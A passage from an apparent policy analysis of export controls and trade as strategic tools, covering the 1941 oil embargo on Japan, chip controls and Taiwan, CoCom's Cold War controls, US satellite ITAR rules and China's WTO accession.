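Japan's leaders also doubted that giving in would end the pressure. Washington wanted Japan to leave its alliance with Germany and withdraw from both Indochina and China. A paper for the September conference predicted that if Japan gave way, the Americans would rearm and then ask for more. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes a general version of this worry, in which a strong state may try to hold back a weaker one's growth. War becomes more likely when the strong state's institutions do little to restrain it. In Pauly's terms, the United States had made a believable threat without believably promising to stop if Japan complied.

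### The case that Japan chose war first

The opposing reading is that the United States imposed the embargo in response to Japanese aggression, and that Japan was heading for a wider war even without it. Japan's army had wanted to expand into Southeast Asia since 1936, four years before the first export controls. Morton writes that by January 1941 the government was printing military currency for the region and Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto had ordered his staff to study an attack on Pearl Harbor. On 2 July 1941, more than three weeks before the asset freeze, an imperial conference approved the move into southern Indochina and declared that the risk of war with Britain and America would not deter Japan.

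The oil embargo helps explain why Japan went to war with the United States that December, but it cannot explain why Japan moved south. Earlier restrictions may also have mattered, since Record thinks Japan's leaders moved south partly because they feared that an oil embargo was coming.

Selling oil to Japan also did harm, because Japan burned American fuel in its war in China. On 24 July Roosevelt told the Japanese ambassador, Kichisaburo Nomura, that ordinary Americans could not understand why their government was supplying oil for aggression, according to a record of the talk archived by ibiblio. Nor had the sales made Japan more moderate, since it put troops in northern Indochina and joined the Axis while still buying American oil. Anyone who thought war was certain by the summer of 1941 had a good reason to stop fuelling the enemy. Record agrees that the embargo made sense as preparation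 for war, but he thinks it made no sense as a way to prevent one.

Record calls Japanese aggression the root cause of the war but thinks a limited deal might have prevented it. Nomura suggested returning to the situation before July, with Japan out of southern Indochina and trade restored. The heads of the American army and navy liked the idea because it would give them time to strengthen their defences in the Pacific. But the deal would have left much of China under Japanese occupation, and nobody can know whether Japan would have kept to it once Germany seemed to be winning in Europe.

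The embargo probably brought the war forward and made a compromise harder, but the conflict came from Japan's ambitions. This supports a limited form of the provocation claim. A year of narrower controls hurt Japan without leading it to attack the United States. Its leaders acted because they had lost nearly all of a vital input at once and could regain it only by abandoning their empire. The United States did not reassure Japan, and Roosevelt never clearly threatened war if Japan moved further south.

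### Chips and an attack on Taiwan

Several writers see a parallel between the oil embargo and American chip controls. The political scientist Graham Allison, quoted in the South China Morning Post, wondered whether the ban on selling chips to Huawei might be a modern equivalent. These writers' fears centre on Taiwan and its chip factories.

China has something to lose by attacking if it can buy those chips, but it might attack to get the factories if it cannot. Taiwan's leaders sometimes call the deterrent effect of the chip trade a "silicon shield", according to Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024). Copeland finds some evidence for this effect in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island. China fired missiles and restricted imports of Taiwanese farm goods, but it did not interfere with the chip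 trade, which supplied more than 90 percent of its high-end chips. Copeland warned that if Beijing came to expect a cut-off, it might decide to take Taiwan before China's economy declined. A prominent Chinese economist had already said that China should seize the chip plants if Washington imposed sanctions like those on Russia.

The October 2022 chip controls, which also covered chips made in Taiwan, came two months after Copeland's article. China has not attacked in the four years since. This is some evidence against the most pessimistic forecasts, but the controls did not restrict most of the chip trade, so it does not show what would happen after a full cut-off.

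Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, doubt that China could gain much by seizing Taiwan's chip factories. The best plants need German optics, American design software, Japanese chemicals and lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC can reportedly disable the machines remotely. China might therefore be unable to make chips in a plant it captured, whereas Japan could expect to get oil from a captured oil field.

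Pham and Scholten still think broad export controls make an attack more likely in the long run. China would lose access to the foreign machines and software it needs if it went to war. Controls take some of them away in advance and push China to replace the rest, so it has less to lose by attacking. Pham and Scholten would limit controls to technology with direct military uses and attach expiry dates and clear conditions for lifting them.

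The argument for denial is that it weakens the rival's ability to attack. Advanced chips go into autonomous weapons and the AI systems that help commanders direct forces, so China would find it harder to win a war without them. The Japanese case gives this some support, since the scrap ban kept Japan's steel output from growing significantly during the war. Pham and Scholten accept that denial delays China, citing estimates that it will not have a working version of ASML's most advanced machine before 2030. They prefer to preserve China's dependence because they assume the danger of war is spread over many years. Someone who thinks the danger is greatest in the next few years could reasonably choose to weaken China's forces now.

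As a compromise, Copeland proposes promising Beijing that it can keep buying Taiwan's chips while refusing it the machines to make its own. In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, Matthew Pottinger (2023) considers a similar policy of tightening limits on chipmaking tools to prolong China's reliance on imports, though he warns of significant costs. Either policy would leave China a reason not to attack. But China could also use the imported chips in its weapons, and refusing it the machines gives it more reason to build its own.

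Cutting off chips differs from cutting off oil most clearly in its effects over time. A navy burns its fuel, so Japan's leaders could work out roughly when their ships would stop. Chips keep working for years, so a data centre that gets no new ones falls behind its competitors but does not shut down. China also makes its own chips, while Japan had very little oil and would not get more by waiting. If China's leaders expect their chips to improve, they have a reason to wait, whereas Japan's leaders in 1941 had a reason to act soon.

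That could change if AI came to decide military power and the controls kept China far behind. China's leaders might then expect, as Japan's did, that their chances in a war would get worse each year. People who expect chip controls to give the United States a decisive military lead therefore have more reason to worry about provoking China than people who expect the controls to fail.

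## Western export controls on the Soviet bloc, 1949–1994

The United States and its allies withheld military and dual-use technology from the Soviet Union for 45 years. Unlike Japan, which was running out of imported oil in 1941, the Soviet Union exported oil, and imports made up only 5 to 10 percent of its national output even in the early 1980s, according to the CIA's *Longer Leadtimes* (1984). An embargo could therefore slow the country down without forcing its leaders to choose between submission and war. The case is a good test of the delay claim, that denial slows the rival more than it harms the democracy, but a poor test of the provocation claim.

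### How CoCom worked

The allies agreed on what to withhold through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work in January 1950, according to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982). By the end, its members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. Delegates met in Paris to negotiate lists of banned goods, which came to include computers, telecommunications equipment and machine tools. The political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno explain in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that CoCom never became a treaty because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. Each member applied the lists through its own licensing system, and CoCom had no legal power over a member that ignored violations.

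Any member could veto another's sale of a listed item to the Soviet bloc, and the United States did so most often, according to Marks in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*. But members could ask for exceptions, and during the détente of the 1970s they asked for thousands a year. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped improve the guidance of Soviet missiles.

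During the Korean War, CoCom's members imposed a "China differential", a set of extra restrictions on China that did not apply to the Soviet Union. They dropped it in 1957 but introduced a narrower version, covering 42 items, in the late 1960s to hinder China's nuclear weapons tests. *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025) describes how competition among the allies weakened this version. Japan, Britain and France all hoped to sell computers to China, so they worked together to loosen the rules. In 1972 Japan's prime minister, Kakuei Tanaka, wanted to take computers to Beijing as gifts but could not get CoCom's approval. By 1975 computers were the only item left under the differential. In 1983 the Reagan administration put China in the same export category as America's European allies, although the most sensitive goods remained restricted.

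### How far behind the Soviet Union was

The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) measured the Soviet lag by comparing when each country first delivered equivalent civilian products.

| Technology | Soviet lag in years |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory | 3–5 |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 |
| Mainframes | 7–8 |
| Supercomputers | at least 9 |
| Magnetic disks | about 10 |

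These figures overstate Soviet progress, because a first delivery is little evidence of how many machines followed or how well they worked. The American company DEC had installed almost 100,000 of its PDP-11 minicomputers by the end of 1981. Soviet industry hoped to make 1,000 minicomputers a year by 1982, most of them modelled on the PDP-11.

Other estimates differ. Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* cites a 1986 CIA report that put Soviet chipmaking eight to nine years behind. The Pentagon, using documents from a KGB defector, calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The Pentagon also favoured tighter controls, and a shrinking lead helped to justify them.

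The Soviet armed forces were still dangerous. The 1983 intelligence estimate in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* put Soviet military technology about five years behind overall and up to 15 years behind in some areas of computing. But in 1988 the Pentagon thought Soviet tanks and artillery were at least as good as Western ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says*.

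### Evidence that the controls caused delay

American intelligence agencies concluded in the CIA's *Dependence of Soviet Military Power on Economic Relations With the West* (1981) that the controls had kept very powerful computers out of Soviet hands but had not stopped illegal purchases of chipmaking machinery. They expected tighter controls to raise Moscow's costs and cause delays, though it would probably still get what it wanted most. If the United States acted alone, the effect would be small, because the Soviet Union could buy elsewhere. Even a joint effort would not greatly affect Soviet weapons until the late 1980s, because new weapons take so long to develop. A government that needed a military lead within two or three years would therefore have gained little from such controls.

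The pattern of the Soviet lag fits the view that export controls worked where the allies could enforce them. Supercomputers, which the controls kept out, were among the weakest Soviet technologies. But they are also among the hardest computers to build, so the Soviet Union might have lagged there even without the controls.

Evading the controls was expensive too. By the early 1980s the KGB had about 1,000 officers abroad stealing technology, including some 60 at a consulate near Silicon Valley and 100 in Tokyo. Soviet organisations also competed for smuggled goods. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, report that a truck factory, the military, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all pursue the same IBM computer and bid up its price. Galeev and Sastry think CoCom worked even though some technology got through.

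Merton suggests that the best indirect evidence that the controls worked may be how hard Moscow lobbied against them. The lobbying shows that Soviet leaders thought the controls were hurting them, but not how many years the controls set them back. The economist Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet technology imports in detail, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. But the 1986 CIA report called export controls only "possibly" a factor in the chip gap and put more blame on Soviet management.

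### What happened to technology that arrived

The CIA had long thought that the Soviet Union wasted much of the foreign technology it obtained. Its analysts wrote in a 1969 assessment that Merton quotes that even when the country imported new plants or bought licences, the Soviet system "delays their introduction and reduces their effectiveness". Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, but a 1975 survey found that 85 percent of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand with tracing paper.

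*Longer Leadtimes* has stronger evidence because it deals with equipment that Soviet industry bought legally, so export controls cannot explain the delays. In the chemical industry, Soviet buyers took 6.7 years on average to go from first inquiry to production, while Western firms took between 3.1 and 3.8. Soviet factories paid almost nothing for tying up capital, so they had little reason to hurry. A manager who stopped production to install new machines risked missing the output target by which superiors judged him. Officials also limited contact with the foreign suppliers who could have explained how the equipment worked.

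Imports still did some good. The CIA's *Significance of Soviet Acquisition of Western Technology* credits them with modernising the car and chemical industries and training Soviet engineers. CIA analysts also found in 1984 that defence and energy projects received special treatment and put foreign equipment to use promptly. CoCom's controls were mainly meant to slow the military sector, where the Soviet system was least wasteful.

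Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Western factory and a Soviet arms factory each need three years to put a new machine to use, and a Soviet civilian factory needs seven. Getting around the controls adds two years for each Soviet factory. The arms factory ends up two years behind the West, entirely because of the controls. The civilian factory ends up six years behind, but the controls account for only two of those years.

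### The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair

In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company, and Kongsberg, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, sold the Soviet Union advanced computer-controlled milling machines. The Japanese machines were worth $17 million. According to Galeev and Sastry, the sale got past licensing officials because Japan's trade ministry registered the machines as older models that CoCom did not restrict, and Norway's trade ministry listed its part of the order as spares for a civilian plant.

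Toshiba at first refused to sell its machines to the Soviet Union, but changed its mind when it learned that French firms were already supplying similar equipment in breach of export controls. A shipyard in Leningrad used the machines to make quieter propellers, which made the submarines fitted with them much harder for NATO to track. American analysts noticed the new propellers in 1987.

Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios outside the Capitol. A 1988 law barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg from selling in the United States for three years and excluded the whole Toshiba group from government contracts. Marks cites an estimate that finding new ways to track the submarines could cost the Pentagon $8 billion, about 470 times the price of the machine tools. A higher estimate, $30 billion, rested mainly on the claim that the United States would have to replace all its nuclear submarines,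 which Merton considers exaggerated.

The affair is good evidence for the transfer claim, since the Soviet navy quickly used a small purchase to create a serious military problem for the West. It also gives the delay claim some support, because if Soviet shipyards could not make such propellers without the machines, the controls had been holding them back until the sale.

### Lind and Mastanduno's three lessons

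The first lesson in *Hard Then, Harder Now* is that a short list of export controls tends to grow. In 1976 a Pentagon panel argued that the United States should protect the know-how behind products more than the products. Officials can often tell whether a machine's buyer is civilian or military, but the same know-how serves both. The Pentagon's new list covered fifteen broad fields of technology. Presidents Carter and Reagan also used export controls to protest against the trial of a Soviet dissident, the invasion of Afghanistan and the crackdown in Poland.

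Politics made it hard to remove items from CoCom's list. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in trucks built at a factory with Western equipment, officials preferred to restrict too much rather than too little. In the 1980s the Pentagon still wanted to restrict personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. The Reagan administration also tried to influence what academics shared (Congressional Research Service 1982), which led to a dispute over scientific secrecy. Lind and Mastanduno think CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its list was narrow. They think a longer list is harder to enforce and gives suppliers more reason to cheat.

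Their second lesson is that technology gets through export controls. A deputy director of the CIA said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. A National Academies panel said that many of the worst losses came from spying, which export controls do little to prevent. Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union fell behind even in technologies it obtained because its economy could not spread or build on them. Factories had few direct links with one another, and civilian and military industry learned little from each other. In the West, firms competing for ordinary customers kept improving the same technologies.

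The third lesson is that controls strain alliances. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, Washington imposed sanctions on the Soviet Union and extended them to European companies, some of which were supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister and a close ally of President Reagan, complained of being "deeply wounded by a friend". European governments told their companies to ignore the American order, and the sanctions had almost no effect on the Soviet Union.

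These problems can make one another worse. A longer control list leads to more evasion, so Washington puts more pressure on its allies, who then become less willing to help. Lind and Mastanduno therefore advise keeping the controls on China narrow and oppose reviving a formal CoCom, since many countries would refuse to choose a side.

### Denial, central planning and Western progress

The Soviet Union may have lagged because the allies withheld technology, because central planning wasted it, or because the West was advancing too fast for it to catch up. All three probably contributed, but the explanations lead to different predictions.

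If denial was the main cause, the gap should have narrowed when the allies relaxed the controls. Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, point out that Washington relaxed them in 1969 and tightened them again ten years later, yet the gap never closed. They add that studies designed to detect an effect of the controls found no substantial one. But by the Pentagon's figures, the lead in microelectronics shrank after years of looser controls. Perhaps looser controls helped Soviet weapons makers much more than they helped civilian industry.

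The Soviet chemical industry was slow to put technology into use even when nobody had withheld it, as one would expect if planning was to blame. Soviet factories were also slow to use Soviet inventions. A 1979 study found that 23 percent of the Soviet inventions it sampled were in use within two years, compared with 66 percent of the American ones and 64 percent of the West German ones.

Soviet mainframes kept improving but stayed about as far behind IBM's, as one would expect if Western progress was the main problem. The first Soviet copies of IBM's machines appeared seven to eight years after the originals, and so did copies of the next generation. Copying made the problem worse, because an engineer who copies a machine starts after its designer has finished and learns less about how to improve it. Access to Western computers may therefore have helped keep the Soviet Union behind, which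 is similar to Jensen Huang's argument for selling chips to China.

A computer memory factory in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, produced far less than its capacity even though nothing was withheld from it. A Japanese company built the plant and handed it over in December 1976, the same year the company stopped making that type of memory itself. The plant could in theory produce 120 million bits a year, but it made fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months because the quality of Soviet metal was so low.

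The existing evidence suggests that central planning explains most of the Soviet bloc's lag in civilian technology, while export controls probably added a few years to the lag in the most advanced computing and in some weapons. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to compare technologies that were equally hard to make but faced different controls. Soviet archives could also show how often weapons ran late because engineers could not buy something they needed. The end of the Cold War provides little evidence on this question because central planning collapsed shortly before CoCom did.

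In 1987 a National Academy panel led by a former Air Force chief of staff estimated that the controls were costing the United States $9 billion and 188,000 jobs a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. Nobody has produced a comparable estimate of Soviet losses, so the claim that the controls hurt Moscow more than they hurt the West is plausible but unproven.

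### China today and the Soviet Union then

China differs from the Soviet Union in ways that make it much harder to isolate.

| | Soviet Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | The Warsaw Pact had at most 10 percent of CoCom members' trade | The largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| Talent | Moscow limited foreign travel and visits by Western advisers | Chinese firms recruit engineers from ASML, TSMC and leading universities |
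| Manufacturing | Soviet computers rarely sold even in the rest of the Eastern bloc | Chinese firms make 80 percent of the world's solar cell exports |
| Allied unity | CoCom's members belonged to alliances against Moscow | Allies disagree about the threat, and Washington negotiates with each separately |

Access to foreign talent may be the most important difference between the Soviet Union and China, because skilled people bring know-how that a stolen machine does not. Galeev and Sastry say the Soviet Union rarely gained foreign engineers as useful as Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, two Americans who defected and helped build its computer industry. China can hire such people openly.

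Levin and colleagues see more similarity between China and the Soviet Union. They note that state-owned and mixed-ownership companies accounted for about two thirds of Chinese corporate research spending in 2019, and that Chinese universities and businesses worked together much less than American ones. They expected these weaknesses to do more than export controls to preserve the American lead. But China's success in batteries and solar power shows that its companies can absorb foreign technology and improve on it, which Soviet civilian industry seldom managed.

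Lind and Mastanduno call this the worst of both worlds, because China can obtain restricted technology and also use it well. But China's ability to use the technology is also an argument for controls. Withholding a machine from a capable competitor may cause a real delay, which it would not do if the machine would have sat unused in a crate. Although controls on China are harder to enforce than CoCom's were, each successful one could have a greater effect.

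A leak also matters more when the rival needs only a small quantity. The Leningrad shipyard needed only a few milling machines, and CIA analysts thought the Soviet Union had enough computers for its most important military projects. Training the most powerful AI models takes more chips than smugglers could easily hide, as Amodei argues, but a few thousand could be enough for some military work, such as modelling nuclear weapons.

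## American satellite export controls, 1999–2014

In March 1999 the United States began to control exports of all commercial satellites and their parts as weapons. CoCom's members had tried to keep to a common list, but no other country with a space industry adopted the American satellite rule, so customers who found it too troublesome could buy from Europe. The case is therefore a good test of the substitution claim, that the rival finds replacements while the democracy's firms lose sales.

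### The failed launches and the law

American companies wanted to use Chinese rockets because they were cheap and because the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 had left few American launches for sale. The Reagan administration agreed to allow this in 1988, partly because it saw China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Impacts to U.S. National Security of Advanced Satellite Technology Exports* (1999). Defense Department monitors were to sit in on technical meetings. The Long March rockets that carried the satellites shared components with China's CSS-4 nuclear missile, so advice that made the rockets more reliable could improve the missile too.

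Supervision weakened in the 1990s. The first Bush administration moved the licensing of many communications satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which did not think it had to require monitors. Three launches in 1995 and 1996 went ahead without them.

Between 1992 and 1996, three Long March rockets failed while carrying American-built satellites. The third tipped over as it left the pad in February 1996, flew for 22 seconds and hit a hillside, destroying a village. Chinese officials reported six deaths, while other accounts put the number at about 100. The House Select Committee's *Satellite Launches in the PRC* (1999), part of the Cox report, describes the investigation. Chinese investigators blamed a broken wire in one part of the rocket's guidance unit. Insurers wanted an outside review, so a senior engineer at Loral, which had built the satellite, led a team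 that included engineers from Hughes, another American satellite maker. The reviewers told the Chinese that their explanation did not account for the flight data and pointed to two other possible locations for the fault. Chinese engineers ran further tests and found the fault in one of those locations.

Loral had no licence for this work and faxed the team's report to Beijing before any American official had seen it. A Defense Department analyst learned of it from a trade newspaper. Loral insisted that it had passed on no significant technology but later settled the case for $20 million, and Hughes and Boeing settled theirs for $32 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology last updated in 2003.

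Officials disagreed about the harm. A government team that reviewed the evidence in 1998 thought the report might have helped the Chinese find the fault sooner. It worried more that they had watched Western engineers diagnose a failure and could apply that skill to every rocket and missile. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that China had gained know-how and assumed, without direct proof, that it would use this in missiles wherever it could.

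In October 1998, two months before the Cox committee approved its report, Congress passed a law that put satellites back under the State Department and on the Munitions List, which covers weapons. The law also barred the president from taking them off again. Satellites became the only dual-use goods that American law required officials to control as weapons, according to the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012).

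### How one American part could decide a sale

The dual-use rules usually exempt foreign products with less than 25 percent controlled American content, but the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which govern items on the Munitions List, have no such minimum. A French company that put a single American component in a satellite therefore needed the US government's permission to sell the satellite to a third country.

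The licensing rules gave foreign satellite builders a reason to avoid American parts even when they were better or cheaper. Suppose an American part would save a European builder $300,000, but there is a one in twenty chance that a licensing delay will hold up the satellite at a cost of $10 million. The expected cost of the delay is $500,000, so the builder is better off paying the extra $300,000 for a French part.

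European companies began advertising satellites as "ITAR-free". In 2010 Robert Gates, then the Defense Secretary, complained that this was drawing away customers and some of the best engineers, according to CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR-Free*. In the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), American companies said the European Space Agency had told European firms to find suppliers outside the United States and had paid for competing products. The agency's study of the rules reportedly led to a redesign that replaced American components with French ones in one star tracker, an instrument that helps a satellite keep its orientation. Some foreign companies have since turned away from American AI suppliers for similar reasons.

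Congress tightened the export rules because of what American firms had taught Chinese rocket engineers. According to a company quoted in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), one foreign manufacturer developed an ITAR-free version of its satellite so that customers could launch it on a Chinese Long March rocket. This allowed China to launch a Western satellite that American officials could not inspect.

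Washington denied less than 1 percent of the space industry's ITAR applications between 2003 and 2006. But the average wait for permission to hold technical discussions with a foreign customer rose from 52 days to 106, and companies could not bid without that permission. Most of the applications involved friendly countries. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licences for satellite parts going to 36 close partners and approved 95.7 percent of them without conditions.

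### The cost to American industry

Between 1995 and 1999, American firms won 75 percent of the world's contracts for commercial geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator. Satellite Today (2000) reported that they won 38 percent in the first seven months of 2000. But seven months is a short time in an industry that sells few satellites a year, and the drop was smaller over a longer period. The Air Force Research Laboratory measured the American share in three ways.

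| American share of | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–98) | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 79% | 65% |
| Geostationary ones only | 72% (1994–98) | 66% | 62% |

The telecommunications bust of the early 2000s cannot explain the fall in the American share of revenue on its own, because a slump lowers one country's share only if it hits that country's firms harder than others. World revenue from making satellites averaged about $10.4 billion a year before the change and $10.2 billion in 2002–2006, while American revenue fell from $6.6 billion to $4.2 billion.

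The export controls probably do not explain all of the fall in the American share of launches. In the late 1990s American companies built most of the satellites for large low-orbit networks such as Iridium and Globalstar, and those orders then ended. The American share fell by 19 percentage points, or by 10 if low-orbit satellites are excluded. Six of those 10 points were lost by 1999–2001, when many of the satellites being launched had been ordered under the old rules, so some of the decline probably began before the controls could have caused it.

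European governments also invested directly in their commercial satellite makers and often preferred to buy European. Those makers brought out three new basic satellite designs in five years, while American firms had introduced none since 1999. American rocket companies' share of the international commercial market also fell, from 40 percent in the late 1990s to 20 percent in 2002–2006, mainly because of price. The American space industry was therefore losing customers even where export rules were not the main problem.

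Estimates of the revenue lost to the controls vary widely. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, put the loss in satellite revenue at $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, or about $2 billion a year, Breaking Defense reported. If American firms had kept their 63 percent share of the market, they would have earned about $2.2 billion more a year in 2002–2006. The trade group's estimate is therefore close to what the loss would be if the controls had caused the entire decline in share.

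In the government's 2007 survey, companies across the space industry attributed $2.35 billion in lost sales over four years to ITAR licensing, or $588 million a year. That was only about 1 percent of the industry's revenue, but about a sixth of what the companies sold abroad. The figure may be too low because it leaves out customers who never asked for an American bid, or too high because it comes from companies that wanted looser rules. A later survey put lost sales for 2009–2012 between $988 million and $2 billion.

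Export controls cost small suppliers the most relative to their sales. Companies together spent an average of $49 million a year on compliance. This was about 1 percent of foreign sales for the large firms that sell complete satellites and services, but nearly 8 percent for makers of simpler parts and materials. In the 2014 assessment, 336 organisations said they had avoided exporting products under ITAR, and one small company said that understanding the rules cost more than the sales might be worth. Small suppliers also depend on exports to help pay for research, according to SpaceNews.

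Some of the losses may be permanent. A European supplier that develops a part to avoid ITAR can keep selling it after the rules change, including to American satellite makers. In the same assessment, 128 organisations said the controls had helped create foreign competitors.

The American satellite industry's total sales rose 44 percent between 2003 and 2006, almost entirely because of domestic customers, and its workforce grew by 22 percent. The controls did limited damage to the Pentagon's supply of satellites in those years, but they worked against any aim of keeping American firms ahead of foreign ones.

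### Loosening the rules for allies

By 2012 the Pentagon and the State Department wanted the law changed. They told Congress that weapons-style controls on ordinary satellites brought no noticeable security benefit, because other countries sold equivalent technology. They also warned that when customers stopped buying American parts, Washington knew less about what other countries were building.

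In early 2013 Congress gave the president back the power to reclassify satellites, and the new rules took effect in 2014. Commercial communications satellites, less powerful imaging satellites and thousands of types of parts moved to the Commerce Department's dual-use list. Military satellites and sixteen sensitive technologies stayed on the Munitions List. Many exports to close allies no longer needed individual licences. In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2024) further reduced the requirements for close partners. American sales since 2014 are poor evidence of whether the reform worked, because SpaceX's reusable rockets and Starlink satellites transformed the industry in the same years.

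Almost nothing changed for China. The 2013 law required officials to refuse licences for satellites and parts going there, and the restriction still applies however little American content a satellite has. A European satellite with one specially designed American connector needs a licence to go to China, which Washington will presumably refuse. Manufacturers that want to sell to Chinese customers or use Chinese rockets therefore still have a reason to avoid American parts.

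The reform also kept strict controls on advice to foreign launch companies, the kind of help that had caused the trouble in 1996. The Departments of Defense and State argued that a country learns more from talking to experienced engineers than from taking a satellite apart. They knew of no unauthorised transfer at more than 100 launches between October 1999 and December 2009, and gave monitors part of the credit. None of those launches was in China, which had last launched an American satellite in June 1999, so the monitors were not tested where the risk was greatest. Even so, the record suggests that Washington could have guarded against another Loral affair without requiring a weapons licence for every part.

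### China's space programme under the ban

China reported 28 successful launches in a row between October 1996 and October 2003. The run began a few months after the Loral review, which had urged better testing and quality control. A Loral executive said in 1997 that Chinese companies had used foreign know-how to improve their rockets. This is some evidence for the transfer claim, though China already had reason to fix its rockets after repeated failures. The improvement came before the 1999 controls, which could not undo it.

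The controls hurt China's business of launching satellites for foreign customers. As of 2003, China had made no commercial launches since 2000, although separate sanctions over missile sales had also blocked it from launching American satellites since 2001. China's government and military launches continued.

The Pentagon and the State Department found in 2012 that China had made significant advances in space while under American sanctions. It had built reconnaissance satellites, a navigation system and anti-satellite weapons. It had also relied heavily on copying foreign designs, and American investigators had linked it to at least 26 major cases since 2006 in which controlled technology was acquired. The departments concluded that looser controls would let China catch up faster. A critic could reply that China had advanced despite the controls. Both claims could be true, and nobody has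 measured how far China would have got with legal access to American parts.

China has since become one of the world's two leading space powers. It completed its navigation network in 2020 and a crewed space station in 2022, and in 2024 it brought back the first samples from the far side of the Moon. It aims to land astronauts on the Moon by 2030. The controls may have delayed some of this, but they did not stop China from building its own advanced space programme.

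The controls' effect on what China could buy depended on whether other countries could do without American parts. After 1999, according to The Space Review, Chinese operators stopped buying communications satellites that came under American export rules and chose European ones instead. But when China tried to buy a complete set of European imaging satellites, shortly before 2012, American law blocked the sale because the satellites contained American technology. China could still buy high-resolution pictures from Western companies, including two American ones, but it did not control the satellites that took them. The United States could therefore deny China something important on its own as long as European builders still needed American parts, but blocking the sale gave those builders another reason to replace the parts.

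## China's entry into world trade and the results of engagement

In 2000, a year after it began to control satellite exports as weapons exports, the United States agreed to make normal trade with China permanent. China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets the rules of international trade, in December 2001. The years that followed provide evidence on the influence claim, which predicts that such ties would moderate China's conduct. They also provide evidence on the transfer and exposure claims, because China learned from the foreign companies that came, and it could threaten to shut them out.

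### What supporters promised

The United States already charged China the same low tariffs as most countries, but the president had to renew this status every year and Congress could overturn the decision. Permanent normal trade relations ended the yearly review. The House of Representatives approved it by 237 votes to 197 in May 2000, and the Senate followed in September by 83 to 15. President Bill Clinton (2000), in *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, said Congress could not decide whether China would join the WTO, only whether Americans would share in the economic benefits when it did.

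Clinton promised commercial gain above all. He called the deal "the equivalent of a one-way street" because China would open its markets while the United States only kept its existing tariffs. He said Chinese tariffs on many goods would fall by half or more in five years, and American companies could sell to China without having to move factories there or "transfer valuable technology".

He also thought China would be more likely to follow international rules, since a body that could issue binding rulings would review some of its most important decisions. His trade representative, Charlene Barshefsky, warned in *USTR Barshefsky West Point Speech on China Trade, Security* that a vote against the deal would threaten Chinese cooperation on arms control and on stopping the spread of dangerous weapons.

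Clinton was more cautious about political opening. He said that WTO membership did not guarantee political reform, and that change would also need outside pressure. Still, he joked that China's attempt to control the internet was like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall. He also expected people to leave state companies, and the government would then lose the power it had as their employer and landlord. Once they were used to making their own choices, they would "demand a greater say".

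### Trade, prices and jobs

China's economy grew from about $1.3 trillion in 2001 to $18.7 trillion in 2024, by the World Bank's figures at current prices. The share of Chinese people living on less than $1.90 a day, the bank's poverty line at the time, fell from 32 percent in 2002 to under 1 percent in 2015. WTO membership doesn't account for all of this progress. Clinton said in his speech that more than 200 million Chinese had escaped extreme poverty in the previous twenty years. *25 Years with the WTO* (Tampubolon, 2026) points out that Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia and Thailand had built up export industries long before China joined. None of them became a rival to the United States, so China's own policies must explain much of the difference.

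American exports of goods to China rose from $19 billion in 2001 to $144 billion in 2024, so Clinton was right that the market would grow. But imports from China rose from $102 billion to $439 billion over the same period. They grew even though the United States had not cut its tariffs, partly because Congress's vote for permanent normal trade relations removed the risk that tariffs on Chinese goods would rise.

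Suppose an American company can build a factory in China for $100 million and save $30 million a year for five years. With no risk of higher tariffs, the factory saves $150 million and is worth building. But if there is a 20 percent chance each year that Congress will raise tariffs and end the savings for good, the expected savings fall to about $81 million, less than the factory costs, and the company keeps production in the United States. The economists Justin Pierce and Peter Schott found in 2016 that American factory jobs fell most in the industries whose tariffs would have risen most if China had lost its status.

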